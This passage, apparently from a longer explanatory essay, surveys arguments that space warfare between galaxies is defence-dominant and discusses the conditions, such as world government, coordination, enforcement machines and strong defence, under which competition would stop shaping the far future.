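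The most detailed argument that defenders would have the advantage is Millidge's 2026 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years apart, in which each side controls a galaxy's resources and has the best technology that known physics allows. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and probably more than it could gain. Millidge is not a physicist and warns that he could easily be wrong about specific points.

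This argument rests largely on distance and the speed of light. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so a defender who keeps moving unpredictably is very hard to hit. Invaders must also carry the fuel they need to stop on arrival, as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. By Sandberg's formulas, a ship travelling at 87% of light speed needs at least 3.7 kg at launch for every kilogram it delivers with a perfect engine, and about 64,000 kg with a fusion rocket.

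Weapons meant only to destroy don't have to stop at their target, so a galaxy could be hard to conquer but easier to ruin. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's physics, disputes several of his steps but accepts that his main conclusion may survive. For instance, he suggests sheltering behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would focus incoming light onto the shelter. He also suggests scattering the population across billions of small habitats, which might mean giving up larger and more efficient structures. If unknown physics let a small group set off a catastrophe that spread through space, such as vacuum decay, defending one galaxy at a time would not be enough.

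(For military satellites today, *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) argues that the attacker has the advantage. Satellites near Earth lack the protection of distance, so this says little about war between galaxies.)

Several of these arguments assume that an attacker wants to gain more than it loses. Sandberg suggests that defenders could threaten to destroy their resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader with a loss. He makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources, and Millidge makes one for attackers with ideological motives. Locusts may fall under both exceptions. They might accept ruinous losses, and some would be pleased to see the defenders destroy their own galaxy. The physical obstacles would still make the attack difficult.

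### When selection would stop

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent competition from determining the future. A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but almost nobody wants. Strong coordination among independent powers could do the same. Or defence could become so strong that each group could ignore its rivals, as foragers on the Andaman Islands could ignore farmers before ships could reach them.

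If none of the three conditions holds, Assadi sees no way to stop competition from shaping the future. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, strong coordination a 50% chance if there is no such government, and a strong defensive advantage an 80% chance if there is neither. The chance that none holds is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. The chance that competition shapes the future is at least 5%, because each condition makes it possible to stop the competition but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

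In space, the first two depend on timing. Hanson argues that while the home system is still growing quickly, it can overtake early defectors with richer and more advanced forces. It loses that ability as growth slows, so a government or treaty would have to set the rules before fast colonists got away. That government or treaty would also have to last a very long time. Sandberg expects clusters of galaxies to lose contact with one another in about 100 billion years, and a government that collapsed after a million years would have lasted only a hundred-thousandth of that time.

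A treaty might work at a distance if every probe carried a machine that both sides had built to enforce it. Assadi discusses such "treaty bots" but doubts that rivals could trust a shared design. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would look correct but give false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

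If territory in space is easier to defend than to conquer, the division of space that the race produces can last without any agreement between groups. Groups can then keep values that would lose in open competition, provided they also control competition within their own borders. To claim territory in the first place, they may have to consume less now, and Assadi is unsure that people would be willing to.

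Meeting another civilisation would start the problem again, as Assadi acknowledges in a note crediting the researcher Lukas Finnveden. A government or treaty that covers everyone descended from Earth has no authority over strangers. Only a defensive advantage would carry over automatically, and Millidge thinks a young civilisation could be very vulnerable to a first strike. Carlsmith expects that a civilisation that had restrained itself would lose to fully grown power-seekers, or get caught in an arms race with them. But a contest between two civilisations would involve only two value systems, and the winner might win just because it started earlier.

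Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. Sandberg calculates that civilisations need not worry about rivals if they arise so far apart that cosmic expansion would keep their frontiers from ever meeting.
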